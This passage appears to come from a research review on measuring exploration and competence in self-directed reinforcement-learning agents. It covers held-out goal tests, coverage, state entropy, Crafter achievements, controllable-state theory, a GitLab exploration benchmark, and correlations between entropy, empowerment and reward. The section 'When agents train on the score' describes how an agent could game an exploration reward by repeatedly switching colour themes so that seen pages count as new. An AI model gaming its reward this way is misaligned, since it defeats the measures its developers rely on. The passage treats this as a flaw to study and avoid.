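*BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent benchmark that uses the same two phases with much harder goals. The agent first practises with a simulated gripper and a few cubes, without any information about the test. It must then build 42 structures, each specified by the positions of the cubes. The structures are hard to build by accident. For a T shape, two cubes must rest side by side on a single one, and they topple unless the agent first turns the bottom cube by 45 degrees, so that its longer diagonal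 supports them both. Another structure, a leaning tower, requires temporary scaffolds and counterweights.

Ghugare and colleagues tested two algorithms that pick goals from the states the agent has already visited. MEGA favours states the agent has rarely visited, and SFL favours goals on which the agent's success varies most. On twelve of the simplest structures, MEGA built both one-cube structures and made progress on those with two cubes. With three cubes, both algorithms achieved almost nothing.

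These failures do not necessarily mean that the agents chose the wrong goals to practise. The benchmark also has a mode in which an agent trains directly on the structure it will have to build, with a reward that rises as the cubes near their places. Four standard algorithms were trained this way on 17 tasks. The best of them did better than the self-directed agents, but none ever succeeded on the more complex structures. Where an agent fails even after practising the exact test goal, we can learn little from a self-directed agent's failure about how it chose its goals. Ghugare and colleagues also could not build a few of the structures themselves, so a zero on those may only mean that they are impossible.

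### Whose goals are on the list?

A held-out test covers the goals the experimenter thought worth testing, and the share of each type affects the result, as it did in Little-Zoo. In IMAGINE, 44 of the 64 test goals involve growing plants. Suppose that imagination raises the agent's success on these goals from 50 to 83 percent, and that with or without it the agent masters the three easy types and fails on flowers. This would fit the published averages. The overall score would then rise by about 23 percentage points if each goal counts equally, but by less than 7 if each of the five types counts equally.

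The REAL organizers drew individual goals at random, but they decided that half the goals should lie on the table and only a fifth should allow any orientation. Ghugare and colleagues instead tried to make each structure require a different skill. They reasoned that an agent that can place two separate blocks needs no new ability to place a third, so a list full of such variants would mostly test the same skill repeatedly.

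Another remedy is to have several people write goals without seeing the agent or each other's lists, and to report a separate score for each list. If an agent reaches 70 percent of the goals on two lists and 20 percent on a third, the gap suggests that the first two authors overlooked a kind of skill or that the third overemphasized it. An average of 53 percent would hide this gap. Independent authors may still overlook the same skills, because people tend to ask for results they find useful, and an agent may have become good at something none of them would think to request.

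### When the agent does not understand the goal

IMAGINE's failure with flowers reflects a missing word rather than a missing skill, since the agent could grasp any red thing on request, including a red flower. Colas and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar word disturbed its behaviour, so that it did worse than if it had ignored the word.

An evaluator can test recognition separately from execution to see whether an agent failed to understand a goal or failed to carry it out. If the agent's goal-achievement function can't recognize success in finished episodes, the agent hasn't understood the request, and its failure to achieve the goal isn't evidence about its motor skills. Colas and colleagues tested recognition using the F1 score, which is high only if the function accepts most of the real successes and little else. The score was 0.98 on training goals and 0.64 on test goals, so a good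 part of the difficulty was in understanding the goals. The function also did poorly on goals involving flowers, so practice could not have helped with those.

Experimenters can avoid the language problem by showing the agent the desired result, as REAL does with an image and BuilderBench does with coordinates. This seems to work well for a single object. The system of Cartoni and colleagues scored 0.222 with images, and a similar system given the object's exact position scored 0.216, so misreading the image can't have held the first system back. With two objects, its score fell to 0.095, compared with 0.060 for random actions. Cartoni and colleagues did not establish whether the system had trouble seeing the objects or moving them.

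Target states have drawbacks too. A picture can't express "jump twice", and it can't easily express "grow any plant", because it has to show some particular plant. Some agents also can't use target states. Cartoni and colleagues list several exploration methods that could not take the REAL test unmodified, because they learn from a reward function and can't accept an image as a goal. Someone would first have to build a translator, and the score would then depend partly on how good the translator was.

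### Goals that a language model already knows

IMAGINE learned its language from scratch, and Colas and colleagues deliberately left out pretrained language models. The REAL rules also barred pretrained networks for recognizing objects. One entrant in 2019 wrote that the second round did not allow the team's best method for picking out objects, because it relied on a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

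Many newer agents contain a language model, which makes it much harder to say which goals are held out. In *Autotelic LLM-based exploration for goal-conditioned RL*, a language model writes the agent's goals as program code for reward functions. An experimenter can keep "slice the red apple" out of the agent's practice, but the model's training data included many recipes, and a success may come more from those recipes than from the practice. Published benchmarks have the same weakness. When Ghugare and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 for plans to build five of their structures, neither produced a correct one. The paper explains how to build all five, so the training data of a newer model may include the solutions.

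One reply is to test agents in worlds invented after the model's training ended, or in so many automatically generated worlds that no text could cover them all. Ghugare and colleagues give the example of Kinetix, a collection of automatically generated two-dimensional physics tasks. A new world needs new rules as well as a new appearance. In a version of Playground where plants grew only with food, an agent that relied on what it had read would keep bringing water, while one that learned from its own attempts would switch to food.

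An easier check is to give the same held-out test to a copy of the agent that has not practised. If the copy scores 60 percent and the trained agent scores 65, self-directed learning added 5 percentage points, and the model could already do the rest. This distinction matters a great deal when judging whether letting an agent set its own goals was worthwhile, though someone who only wants a capable robot may not care about it.

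## How is exploration measured?

A score on held-out goals depends on who chose the goals. Exploration measures instead record where an agent went and what it changed while it practised, so they work even for agents that can't be given a goal. The main ones are coverage, state entropy and the number of distinct outcomes the agent achieved from a list. Someone still has to decide when two states count as different, and that decision can reverse the ranking of two agents.

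### Coverage

For a maze divided into cells, coverage (the share reached at least once) is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of cells visited}}{\text{number of cells}}$$

An agent that has entered 60 of 200 cells has a coverage of 0.3, whether it entered each cell once or a thousand times.

Researchers often don't know how many states an agent could reach, so they report only how many it did reach. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots without any external reward and counted the distinct positions they reached. After 500 million time steps, a four-legged robot had visited about 2,500 positions in one maze, a humanoid robot had visited about 230 in another, and a robot arm had moved a cube to about 135,000. Researchers can use such counts to compare two methods in the same environment, but not to compare exploration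 across environments. For example, the humanoid may have explored a larger share of its maze than the four-legged robot did, even though it visited fewer positions.

The counts also depend on how long the agent explores. After 50 million steps, the four-legged robot had visited about 1,900 positions and the arm had moved its cube to about 40,000. Ten times as much practice added 30 percent to the robot's count and more than tripled the arm's. The four-legged robot may have had little of the maze left to explore, or it may have been stuck behind an obstacle with most of the maze unvisited. We can't tell which from the count without knowing the size of the maze.

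### State entropy

Coverage ignores how an agent divides its time. State entropy measures how widely and evenly it spreads its visits. If the agent has visited state $s$ a total of $N_s$ times, the share of its visits that fall on $s$ is $p(s) = N_s / \sum_{s'} N_{s'}$, and the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_s p(s)\,\log_2 p(s)$$

The entropy of an agent's state visits is in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An agent that never leaves one state has an entropy of 0. For $n$ states, entropy is highest when the agent visits each state equally often. This maximum is $\log_2 n$ bits, or 3 bits for eight states.

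Unvisited states add nothing to the entropy, so the evaluator doesn't need to know how many there are. But an agent that concentrates its practice in a few states gets a lower score. Suppose an agent visits each of eight cells 100 times, then finds something difficult to do in the eighth and returns there 10,000 times to work on it. Its coverage does not change, but its entropy falls from 3 bits to about 0.5. An evaluator can partly avoid this problem by computing entropy separately for each stage of training, though an agent that is learning one hard skill will still look like one that is stuck.

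### Crafter and its 22 achievements

Another approach is to count outcomes from a list, as Colas and colleagues did with IMAGINE's interesting interactions. The best-known list belongs to Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft, which Hafner (2021) introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*. The player looks for food and water, fights monsters, collects materials and builds tools on a map of 64 by 64 squares, but sees only a small area around itself. The game recognizes 22 achievements. Some are easy, such as collecting wood, but collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. To make one, the player needs wood, coal, iron, a table and a furnace. The furnace requires stone, and mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe.

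Crafter generates a new map for every episode, so an agent can't cover one map over its lifetime. Achievements can be counted across episodes, because collecting coal, for example, is the same achievement on every map. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, compared children, adults and trained agents in a slightly simplified version of the game. They averaged map coverage over episodes and calculated the share of achievements that each player had unlocked at least once. They also measured breadth and depth separately. Breadth rewards completing the achievements level by level from the easiest up, while depth depends only on the most advanced achievement reached. A player who rushes towards iron tools and ignores everything else scores high on depth and low on breadth.

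Counting the achievements an agent unlocks at least once gives a lot of credit for luck. If an agent that acts at random has a 1 percent chance of unlocking an achievement in each episode, it has a 95 percent chance of unlocking it at least once in 300 episodes. Hafner therefore reports a success rate for each achievement, the share of training episodes in which the agent unlocked it, and combines the 22 rates into a single score that favours unlocking many different achievements. In 2021, human experts scored 50.5 percent. Two agents that explored without reward scored 2.1 and 2.0 percent, hardly more than the 1.6 percent scored by an agent that acted at random.

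Hafner also limited agents to a million steps, arguing that with a larger budget the benchmark would compare computing resources rather than algorithms. Mohamed and colleagues later trained their agents for a billion steps in Craftax-Classic, a much faster version of the game, so their results can't be compared directly with Hafner's.

A fixed list of achievements leaves out some of what agents do. Hafner saw agents dig tunnel systems and build bridges and houses, none of which is among the 22 achievements.

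### When states are continuous or images

In a continuous world an agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, so a raw count of distinct states mostly measures how long the agent ran. The simplest remedy is binning, or dividing the state space into a grid and counting the cells the agent visits. The count depends on cell size. A robot that shuffles within a 10-centimetre square visits one cell if cells are 10 centimetres wide, but up to 100 if they are 1 centimetre wide.

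Binning also fails when a state consists of many numbers. The four-legged robot of Mohamed and colleagues observes 29 numbers, mainly the angles and speeds of its joints. Ten bins for each would make $10^{29}$ cells. The robot could visit at most $5 \times 10^8$ of them in 500 million steps, so every agent's coverage would be practically zero. Mohamed and colleagues therefore binned only the two coordinates of the robot's position in the maze. For the humanoid they added the height of its torso, and for the arm they used the position of the cube. This makes the count meaningful, but a four-legged robot could learn to stand on its hind legs without raising its score.

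Counting distinct states works even less well when the states are images. Two pictures of the same room that differ in a single pixel count as different states, and a screen of random static would produce new states forever. Researchers therefore often pass each image through a neural network that reduces it to a short list of numbers, called features, and measure how widely the features vary. One exploration method, Active Pre-Training (APT), trains its network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same observation and dissimilar features to different observations.

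Features are continuous too, but an evaluator can estimate their entropy without any bins. The method takes $n$ observations and measures the distance $r_i$ from each one to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the others. Where the agent has spent much time, the observations are crowded and the distances short. A standard estimate is

$$\hat{H} = C + \frac{d}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 r_i$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $C$ is a constant that depends only on $n$, $k$ and $d$. APT uses distances of this kind as the agent's reward.

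This estimate depends on the scale of the features. If a network doubles all its outputs, every distance doubles and the estimate rises by $d$ bits. With 64 features, that is a gain of 64 bits for an agent whose behaviour has not changed. Comparing two agents this way therefore requires running both sets of observations through the same fixed network, not through the networks each agent trained.

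An evaluator who can read the game's state directly can also design a summary of it by hand. To compute entropy in Crafter, Lidayan and colleagues described each state by what the player was facing, what it was carrying and whether its health or supplies had just increased. They left out the exact position of trees and most other details of the map, so two players facing trees in different forests could count as being in the same state if they carried the same items. Lidayan and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to this choice of summary.

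### How the ranking can reverse

Suppose a room contains one movable object. Agent X divides its time equally among 8 positions and never touches the object. Agent Y divides its time equally between only 2 positions but puts the object into 8 configurations, each equally often. The entropy of X's positions is $-8 \times \frac{1}{8}\log_2\frac{1}{8} = 3$ bits, and the entropy of Y's positions is 1 bit. The entropy of the object's configurations is 0 bits for X and 3 bits for Y.

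| What the evaluator records | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the agent | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| Configuration of the object | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Both together | 3 bits | 3 to 4 bits |

X explores more than Y if the evaluator tracks the agent, but less if the evaluator tracks the object. Coverage shows the same reversal, since X has reached 8 agent positions and 1 object configuration, while Y has reached 2 agent positions and 8 object configurations.

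Even when the evaluator records both positions and objects, the ranking can depend on how finely each is measured. Y's combined entropy is 4 bits if its position and the object's configuration vary independently, and 3 bits if the configuration determines where Y stands, so Y scores at least as high as X on the last row. Suppose the evaluator then divides each position into four smaller ones. If X wanders evenly within its old positions while Y always stands on the same two spots, X's combined entropy rises to 5 bits and Y's remains at 4 or below. X again scores higher, only because the evaluator measured position more finely. A combined state gives the most weight to whatever has the most distinguishable values, which may have little to do with what is worth exploring. Reporting the entropy of positions and objects separately is usually more informative.

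### Reaching a state and being able to return

All of these measures count a state even if the agent reached it by accident. Someone who wants to use the agent cares more about whether it can reach that state again. Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues (2020) note in *Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs* that an agent trained to spread its visits evenly may not learn how to reach any particular state efficiently.

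They build on a theory that began with Lim and Auer (2012), in *Autonomous Exploration For Navigating In MDPs*, who wanted a setting simple enough to measure self-directed learning precisely. The agent starts in a state $s_0$, receives no reward and has to learn its way around. It can return to $s_0$ at any time with a reset action. Let $v_\pi(s_0 \to s)$ be the average number of steps that a policy $\pi$ needs to get from $s_0$ to $s$. A state is $L$-controllable if some policy gets there in at most $L$ steps on average:

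$$S_L = \left\{\, s : \min_\pi v_\pi(s_0 \to s) \le L \,\right\}$$

Tarbouriech and colleagues use a small diagram to show the difference between visiting a state and controlling it. In a similar example, the only way out of the start is a chute that drops the agent into one of five rooms at random, and a one-way door leads from each room to the same hall. The agent can always reach the hall in two steps. To reach a particular room, it needs five drops and four resets on average, or nine steps. For $L = 3$, the hall is therefore controllable and the rooms are not, although they are closer to the start. After a few dozen attempts, the agent will probably have visited all seven states, which gives a coverage of 100 percent, but it can reach only the start and the hall on demand within three steps.

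Learning to reach every $L$-controllable state can take impossibly long. According to Tarbouriech and colleagues, Lim and Auer showed that the number of steps may grow exponentially with $L$, because the way to a controllable state may lead through states that the agent can't reliably reach. The theory therefore counts only the states that the agent can reach by way of others it already controls. Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2023), in *Layered State Discovery for Incremental Autonomous Exploration*, show how to build this set in layers:

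$$K_1 = \{s_0\}, \qquad K_{j+1} = \left\{\, s : V^*_{K_j}(s_0 \to s) \le L \,\right\}$$

Here $V^*_{K_j}(s_0 \to s)$ is the shortest average travel time among policies that reset whenever the agent is outside $K_j$. In a corridor of numbered squares with $L = 3$ and the start at 0, the first layer is square 0, the next adds square 1, and two more add squares 2 and 3. Square 4 is four steps away, so the set stops growing. In the chute example, the set contains only the start, because to reach the hall the agent would have to pass through a room it can't choose. The definition excludes the hall, even though the agent can reach it every time, to keep the problem manageable.

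The agent must also find a good policy for reaching each state in the set, and researchers have gradually raised the standard. Suppose $L = 100$, the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is 10 percent, and a state is 5 steps from the start. Lim and Auer's criterion accepts a policy that takes up to 110 steps to reach it. Tarbouriech and colleagues' criterion allows up to 15 steps, and Chen and colleagues' allows up to 5.5.

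An algorithm's score in this theory is the number of steps it needs to meet the criterion, with fewer being better. Cai, Ma and Du (2022), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Autonomous Exploration and Multi-Goal Stochastic Shortest Path*, proved that in the worst case every algorithm needs on the order of

$$\frac{L\,S\,A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

steps, where $S$ is the number of states in the set and $A$ the number of actions. With $L = 10$, 100 states, 4 actions and a tolerance of 10 percent, this comes to 400,000, give or take a constant factor. The guarantees for the earlier algorithms grew with $L^3$, whereas Cai and colleagues found one that grows only in proportion to $L$. Their guarantee depends on the number of states within $2L$ steps, however, and Chen and colleagues show that this can be exponentially larger than the number just beyond $L$. Their own algorithm avoids the problem, works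 even if the world has infinitely many states, and matches the lower bound under an additional assumption about how clearly the layers are separated.

The set of reliably reachable states is finite even in an infinite world, so its size can serve as the denominator that plain coverage often lacks. Computing the set exactly requires the probability of every transition, which is available only for small simulated worlds. In other worlds, an evaluator could sample states the agent has visited, ask it to return to each one from the start several times, and count the states it reaches within a set number of steps. This test works only for agents that accept goals, and it measures competence as defined earlier. Competence is closely linked to reliable reachability because a policy that needs at most $L$ steps on average to reach a state must reach it within $2L$ steps at least half the time. Otherwise,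 its average would be higher than $L$.

### Counting functions in software

Nica, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Autonomous UI Exploration*, adapted coverage to software. Their benchmark, UIExplore-Bench, places an agent in a private copy of GitLab, a website where programmers store and discuss code, and lets it take 2,000 actions without a task. If $F_t$ is the set of functions that the screen or page offers at step $t$, the score after $T$ steps is the number of distinct functions the agent has come across:

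$$\text{UFO@}T = \left|\,F_1 \cup F_2 \cup \dots \cup F_T\,\right|$$

The abbreviation stands for "UI-functionalities observed". Links to two different projects count as one function because both open a project. Two "Home" buttons that look different, however, may count as two. Some of these grouping rules were written by hand for GitLab, so another website would need its own.

Nobody knows how many functions GitLab has under these rules, so Nica and colleagues compared agents with people. Three people with different levels of experience explored the site for an hour each and came across 2,196, 2,228 and 2,722 functions. An agent's score is its count as a percentage of the three people's average. Scores can exceed 100, and the most experienced person scored 114.

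Nica and colleagues compared simple search methods with an agent of their own, UIExplore-AlGo. In this agent, one language model proposes small tasks, such as creating a project, and another carries them out, both of them models from late 2024. The scores below are for agents that could read the code of each page:

| Starting point | Following links, nearest first | UIExplore-AlGo |
|---|---|---|
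| Site full of projects | 89.5% | 80.4% |
| Same site without projects | 30.5% | 74.9% |
| No projects or users, logged out | 5.8% | 76.4% |

A program that only follows links sees more of the full site than an agent that sets itself tasks. The empty site has little to see until someone registers and creates a project, and the link-following program does neither. All the percentages use the human average from the full site, so they don't show how well a person would have done on the empty one.

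An agent can also see a function without trying it. Nica and colleagues report the number of distinct functions each agent acted on as a percentage of its steps. On the full site, this works out to roughly 340 functions for the link-follower, out of about 2,100 seen, and 680 for UIExplore-AlGo, which came second on functions seen with about 1,900.

The ranking also depends on how many steps the agents are allowed. Among agents that saw only the screen, an adapted version of an earlier method called GUI-Bee led after 500 steps with an average score of 22.9 percent, against 21.0 percent for UIExplore-AlGo. After 2,000 steps, UIExplore-AlGo scored 59.0 percent and GUI-Bee 33.7 percent, even though GUI-Bee was told exactly where the clickable elements were. Most of these figures come from a single run per agent, which is a serious weakness. When Nica and colleagues ran UIExplore-AlGo three times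 in one setting, one run did no better than the simple methods because it never created a project.

### When agents train on the score

If an exploration measure is also used as a reward, the agent can exploit any flaw in it. Nica and colleagues give an example from GUI-Bee, whose developers measured exploration by counting distinct page structures. Changing GitLab's colour theme alters a label near the top of every page's code, so every page the agent has already seen counts as new. An agent rewarded by this count could increase its reward by repeatedly switching themes. Nica and colleagues rejected the count partly for this reason, but they invite others to train agents on the measure they developed, whose hand-written rules may have loopholes that nobody has yet had a reason to look for.

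A milder problem arises when the agent's reward is based on the same quantities that the evaluator measures. Mohamed and colleagues reward an agent for reaching states from which the future is hard for its learned model to predict. In one version of their experiment, the model used the robot's complete state. In another, it used only the coordinates that they would later count, such as the position of the cube. Their method covered more positions than the alternatives in both versions, but the result with the complete state is more impressive because nothing in that reward indicated which parts of the state would be counted.

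Training on a measure doesn't guarantee a high score on it either. Lidayan and colleagues trained 13 agents with APT, which rewards state entropy, and 13 with each of two other methods. One rewarded agents for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar territory, and the other mainly for unlocking achievements. The APT agents had the lowest state entropy of the three groups. This is probably because APT spreads an agent's visits over features learned by the agent's own network, while Lidayan and colleagues computed entropy from what the player was facing and carrying. An agent could therefore earn APT's reward by seeing varied landscapes, but still score low on their measure if its inventory stayed empty.

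## Do high exploration scores go with competence?

Coverage and entropy measure where an agent has been, but an evaluator usually wants to know what it can do. If agents that explore more are also more competent, an easily computed exploration score could replace a more laborious test. Two studies looked for this link by comparing many players' exploration scores with their game points, resemblance to human play, or progress through a survival game. None of these strictly measures competence, because nobody gave the players a goal and counted how often they reached it. Both studies use entropy, information gain and empowerment.

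### Information gain and empowerment

Information gain measures how much an agent's experience has taught it about how its world works. If $z$ stands for the unknown rules of the world and $d$ for the data the agent has collected, then

$$I = H(z) - H(z \mid d)$$

where $H(z)$ is the agent's uncertainty before it saw the data and $H(z \mid d)$ is what remains afterwards. An agent that knows only that a door leads to one of four rooms, all equally likely, has 2 bits of uncertainty. Opening the door once gains it 2 bits, and opening it again gains nothing.

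The exact calculation requires a belief about every possible transition, so researchers often use counts instead. Lidayan and colleagues credit a player with $\log(1 + N_{s,a})$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$ a total of $N_{s,a}$ times. In base 2, the first try adds 1 bit, the second 0.58 and the third 0.42. They divide the gain in each episode by the number of transitions in it, then average over episodes.

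Empowerment measures how much influence an agent has over what happens next. In state $s$ it is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} \left[\,H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s)\,\right]$$

where $A$ is the action, $S'$ is the next state, and the maximum runs over all ways of dividing the agent's choices among its actions. Suppose an agent faces four buttons and four doors. If each button reliably opens a different door, empowerment is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If every button opens a door at random, the outcomes are just as varied but the agent has no say in them, and empowerment is 2 − 2 = 0 bits. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes empowerment as a combination of controllability and variety, whereas state entropy captures only the variety.

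Some researchers calculate empowerment from the choices the agent actually makes, instead of taking the maximum over all the ways it could act. An expert that always presses the same button then has an empowerment of zero, however many doors it could have opened. Both versions are called empowerment, but they can rank a skilled agent very differently.

There is a theoretical reason to expect empowerment and competence to go together. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, adapt an earlier proof to show that, for an agent that looks far enough ahead,

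$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,\bar{V}$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the agent's empowerment under its actual choices, $\bar{V}$ is its average total reward (plus a bonus for varied actions), and $\beta$ describes how strongly its choices favour reward. High empowerment therefore guarantees a high $\bar{V}$. But the average is over rewards spread uniformly across states, which the scoring rule of a particular game need not resemble. The proof also assumes that the agent prefers actions that promise more reward, so it offers no guarantee about an agent that acts at random.

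### Three Atari games and Minecraft

In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) compared agents in the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge, and in a Minecraft task that rewards chopping wood. They ran seven agents in each Atari game. One trained on the game's points, two on different forms of curiosity, and two on curiosity and points together. The other two did not learn; one acted at random and one did nothing. They ran only five agents in Minecraft because it was slower. The study covered 26 pairs of agent and environment and 2.1 billion time steps in total.

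To count states, Matusch and colleagues shrank every image to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness, and treated images as the same if the shrunken versions matched. They then computed each measure over an agent's whole lifetime. Across the 26 pairs, the correlations were:

| Measure | With human similarity | With task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
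| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

A correlation of 0.54 means that entropy accounts for about 29 percent of the variation in reward, so the two are related, but only loosely.

The correlations with human similarity look more impressive. Matusch and colleagues note that two of them exceed the correlation between human similarity and task reward, which was 0.67, and suggest exploration measures for designing agents that behave like people. However, they define human similarity as

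$$\frac{\text{number of distinct images seen by both agent and humans}}{\text{number of distinct images seen by either}}$$

This measure is close to a coverage score in which the places to visit are the images that people saw. Suppose people saw 100 distinct images. An agent that saw 20 of them and nothing else scores 20/100, or 0.20. An agent that saw 60 of them and 140 others scores 60/240, or 0.25, although most of the images it saw never appeared in human play. The formula ignores the order of the images and the actions between them. Agents with high entropy see many images, so it is not surprising that they also share more of them with people. The overlaps were small, at most 3.5 percent in Breakout and 0.004 percent in Minecraft.

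Matusch and colleagues also tried a similarity measure that accounts for how often each image occurred. It had a correlation of 0.77 with entropy and only 0.26 with task reward. Their ranking therefore holds with either formula, but both formulas compare what the players saw and don't test whether an agent can do what a person can.

### The same comparison, game by game

The correlations with task reward differ widely between environments, which the pooled figures don't show. The table below gives the correlations for each environment. The last column leaves out the agent that did nothing and is calculated from the values that Matusch and colleagues published for each agent.

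| Environment | Information gain | Empowerment | Entropy | Entropy, without the idle agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Seaquest | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.28 | −0.13 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.19 | −0.12 |
| Minecraft | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.98 | Too little variation in reward |

An idle agent sees little and earns nothing, so including one raises the correlation between entropy and reward. In Minecraft, that correlation was 0.98, but it comes almost entirely from the idle agent, since the other four all earned between 0.0011 and 0.0013 per step. In Montezuma's Revenge, removing the idle agent lowers the correlation between entropy and human similarity from 0.83 to about 0.05. An idle agent is easy to spot without an entropy score. Among agents that do move, entropy correlated with reward only in Breakout, and even there much of the correlation comes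 from the random agent, which scored low on both.

None of these figures is precise, because each environment has only five to seven agents, and Matusch and colleagues present them only as exploratory. The pooled correlations are statistically significant, but the 26 pairs are not independent because they come from the same seven agents.

These measures can mislead, because a random agent sometimes scores highest. In Breakout, the random agent narrowly had the highest empowerment but earned only about a twentieth of the best agent's reward. Nearly every action in Breakout moves the paddle, and Matusch and colleagues computed empowerment from the agents' actual choices, which favours an agent that varies its actions as much as possible. In Minecraft, the random agent had the highest entropy and information gain, probably because swinging the camera around produces many different images.

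Both curiosity methods ran with and without the game's points, so each method can also be compared with itself. In Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge, adding the points raised the reward and lowered the entropy in all four comparisons, because an agent explores less once it finds rewarding behavior. For one method in Montezuma's Revenge, entropy fell from 8.4 to 7.5 while the reward rose nearly twentyfold.

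For information gain, even the sign of the correlation depends on the formula. Matusch and colleagues counted each distinct transition only once, reasoning that the games are nearly deterministic, so a repeated transition adds little information. This gave the correlation of 0.49 with reward. Counting every repetition gave −0.44, while using the logarithm or square root of the counts gave 0.55 and 0.52 respectively. Only one of the four versions gave a negative correlation, but it used the standard way of updating the belief.

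### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

Lidayan and colleagues tested the link in people as well as agents, using the survival game Crafter. They analysed 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 or older, who played for up to 20 minutes. The players learned what the buttons did, but had no stated objective and saw no score. Lidayan and colleagues compared the players with the three groups of 13 trained agents and with agents that acted at random.

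Each player received five exploration scores: map coverage, the share of achievements unlocked at least once, their breadth and depth, and the average share unlocked per episode. On average, adults scored higher than children on every score except breadth.

Among people, entropy and empowerment correlated positively with the scores based on achievements, while information gain did not. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a player can gain a lot of information by trying many actions in every state, even though most do nothing. With the logarithmic formula, 100 useless actions tried once each yield a total of 100 bits, whereas one useful action repeated 100 times in the same state yields 6.7 bits.

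Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues infer that variety (entropy) may be the better guide early on, and control (empowerment) once a player has seen most kinds of state.

The way the measures were calculated may partly explain these results. The summary of a state includes the player's inventory, so making a first pickaxe both earns an achievement and puts the player in a state it can't have visited before. Entropy and the achievement scores therefore partly count the same events. This would matter less for an agent whose skills don't change its inventory, such as one that learns to fight well.

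Time played is another possible explanation. Lidayan and colleagues add up empowerment over all states, and players were free to stop early, so someone who plays for longer has more time to unlock achievements and accumulate empowerment. Information gain is an average per transition, and among people it fell as play went on. A longer session could therefore raise achievements and empowerment and lower information gain without any difference in skill. Time played explains the link with achievements per episode less well, although longer episodes would still give players more time to unlock achievements.

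The link was weaker among the trained agents. Agents rewarded for achievements did better on most of the exploration scores than agents rewarded for crossing into unfamiliar territory, but the two groups had about the same entropy and empowerment, so an evaluator using only those two measures would have missed the difference. The APT agents were rewarded for state entropy but had the lowest entropy, information gain and empowerment of the three groups.

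Lidayan and colleagues also recorded what players said to themselves and used a language model to identify remarks that expressed a goal, such as "I need meat!" Among ten children who talked enough to analyse, the share of such remarks had a correlation of 0.8 with achievements per episode. The share of questions had no such correlation, and neither did the share of goal remarks among adults. Ten children are too few to support a firm conclusion, and Lidayan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

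### Does raising the score improve the agent?

A correlation across players does not show that raising an agent's entropy or empowerment would make it more competent. Skilled players may reach more places simply because they survive longer. Training agents to increase these measures is a better test, and it has given mixed results.

In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) rewarded agents for novelty, information gain or empowerment in small grid worlds. In a world with lava and slippery ice, the simplest version of the information-gain agent discovered the most states, but often slid to its death while trying to learn how the ice behaved. The empowerment agent stayed where it started and never died. Adding these two agents' rewards gave the most discoveries per death.

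Mantiuk and colleagues let agents that learn their own model of the world practice without external reward, then tested them in new layouts with one. Novelty and information gain worked best as intrinsic rewards in predictable worlds, and empowerment worked best in unpredictable ones. In predictable worlds, the empowerment agents settled in open areas far from any obstacle, which kept their options open but taught them little. In a harmless world with randomly moving walls, the information-gain agent had high entropy because it saw a great variety of things, but it hardly ever reached the goal during practice because it kept watching the walls.

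These results are consistent with Lidayan and colleagues' suggestion that variety should come first and control later, since combined rewards generally did at least as well as either reward alone. But they are evidence against using either measure by itself as a sign of competence.

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) reports a similar result from a larger comparison. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues trained agents on 24 different internal rewards and tested how well the resulting world models supported later tasks. Curiosity-based rewards, including information gain, did best as a group, but no single reward was best everywhere. Many rewards based on entropy or control beat random exploration in simulated robots with direct information about their joints, but not in an image-based version of Crafter. Lidayan and colleagues found a different ranking among people, where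 information gain was the measure that failed. The two findings are compatible because an experience can improve a world model without producing any achievements at the time.

Another weakness of lifetime scores as a measure of competence is that they include everything an agent reached during practice, even if its final policy no longer goes there. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) therefore reports both how much practice each method needs to cover a maze and how much experience the finished policy needs to cover it again. An agent that forgets each part of the maze as it moves on to the next can cover the maze quickly during practice but end up with a policy that is slow to cover it again.

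### Language-model agents

Song and colleagues tested empowerment on agents that work through text. They trained neural networks to distinguish what followed an action from what happened in other episodes, and estimated empowerment from how much knowing the action helped. In a small grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, empowerment rose and fell with average reward as they changed the model, its memory or its instructions. Removing the instruction to reason step by step cut empowerment in the grid world from 0.19 to 0.01 bits.

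Results on realistic tasks depended on the domain, just as the Atari results depended on the game. Song and colleagues ran four models on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of websites. Empowerment correlated with reward at 0.83 to 0.94 in three domains but showed no relation to it in the fourth, online shopping. They suspect that the shopping tasks required reasoning about prices, which control over the website doesn't provide. The correlation pooled over all four domains was 0.39, still higher than for the measures of variety they tried, which ranged from −0.04 to 0.16.

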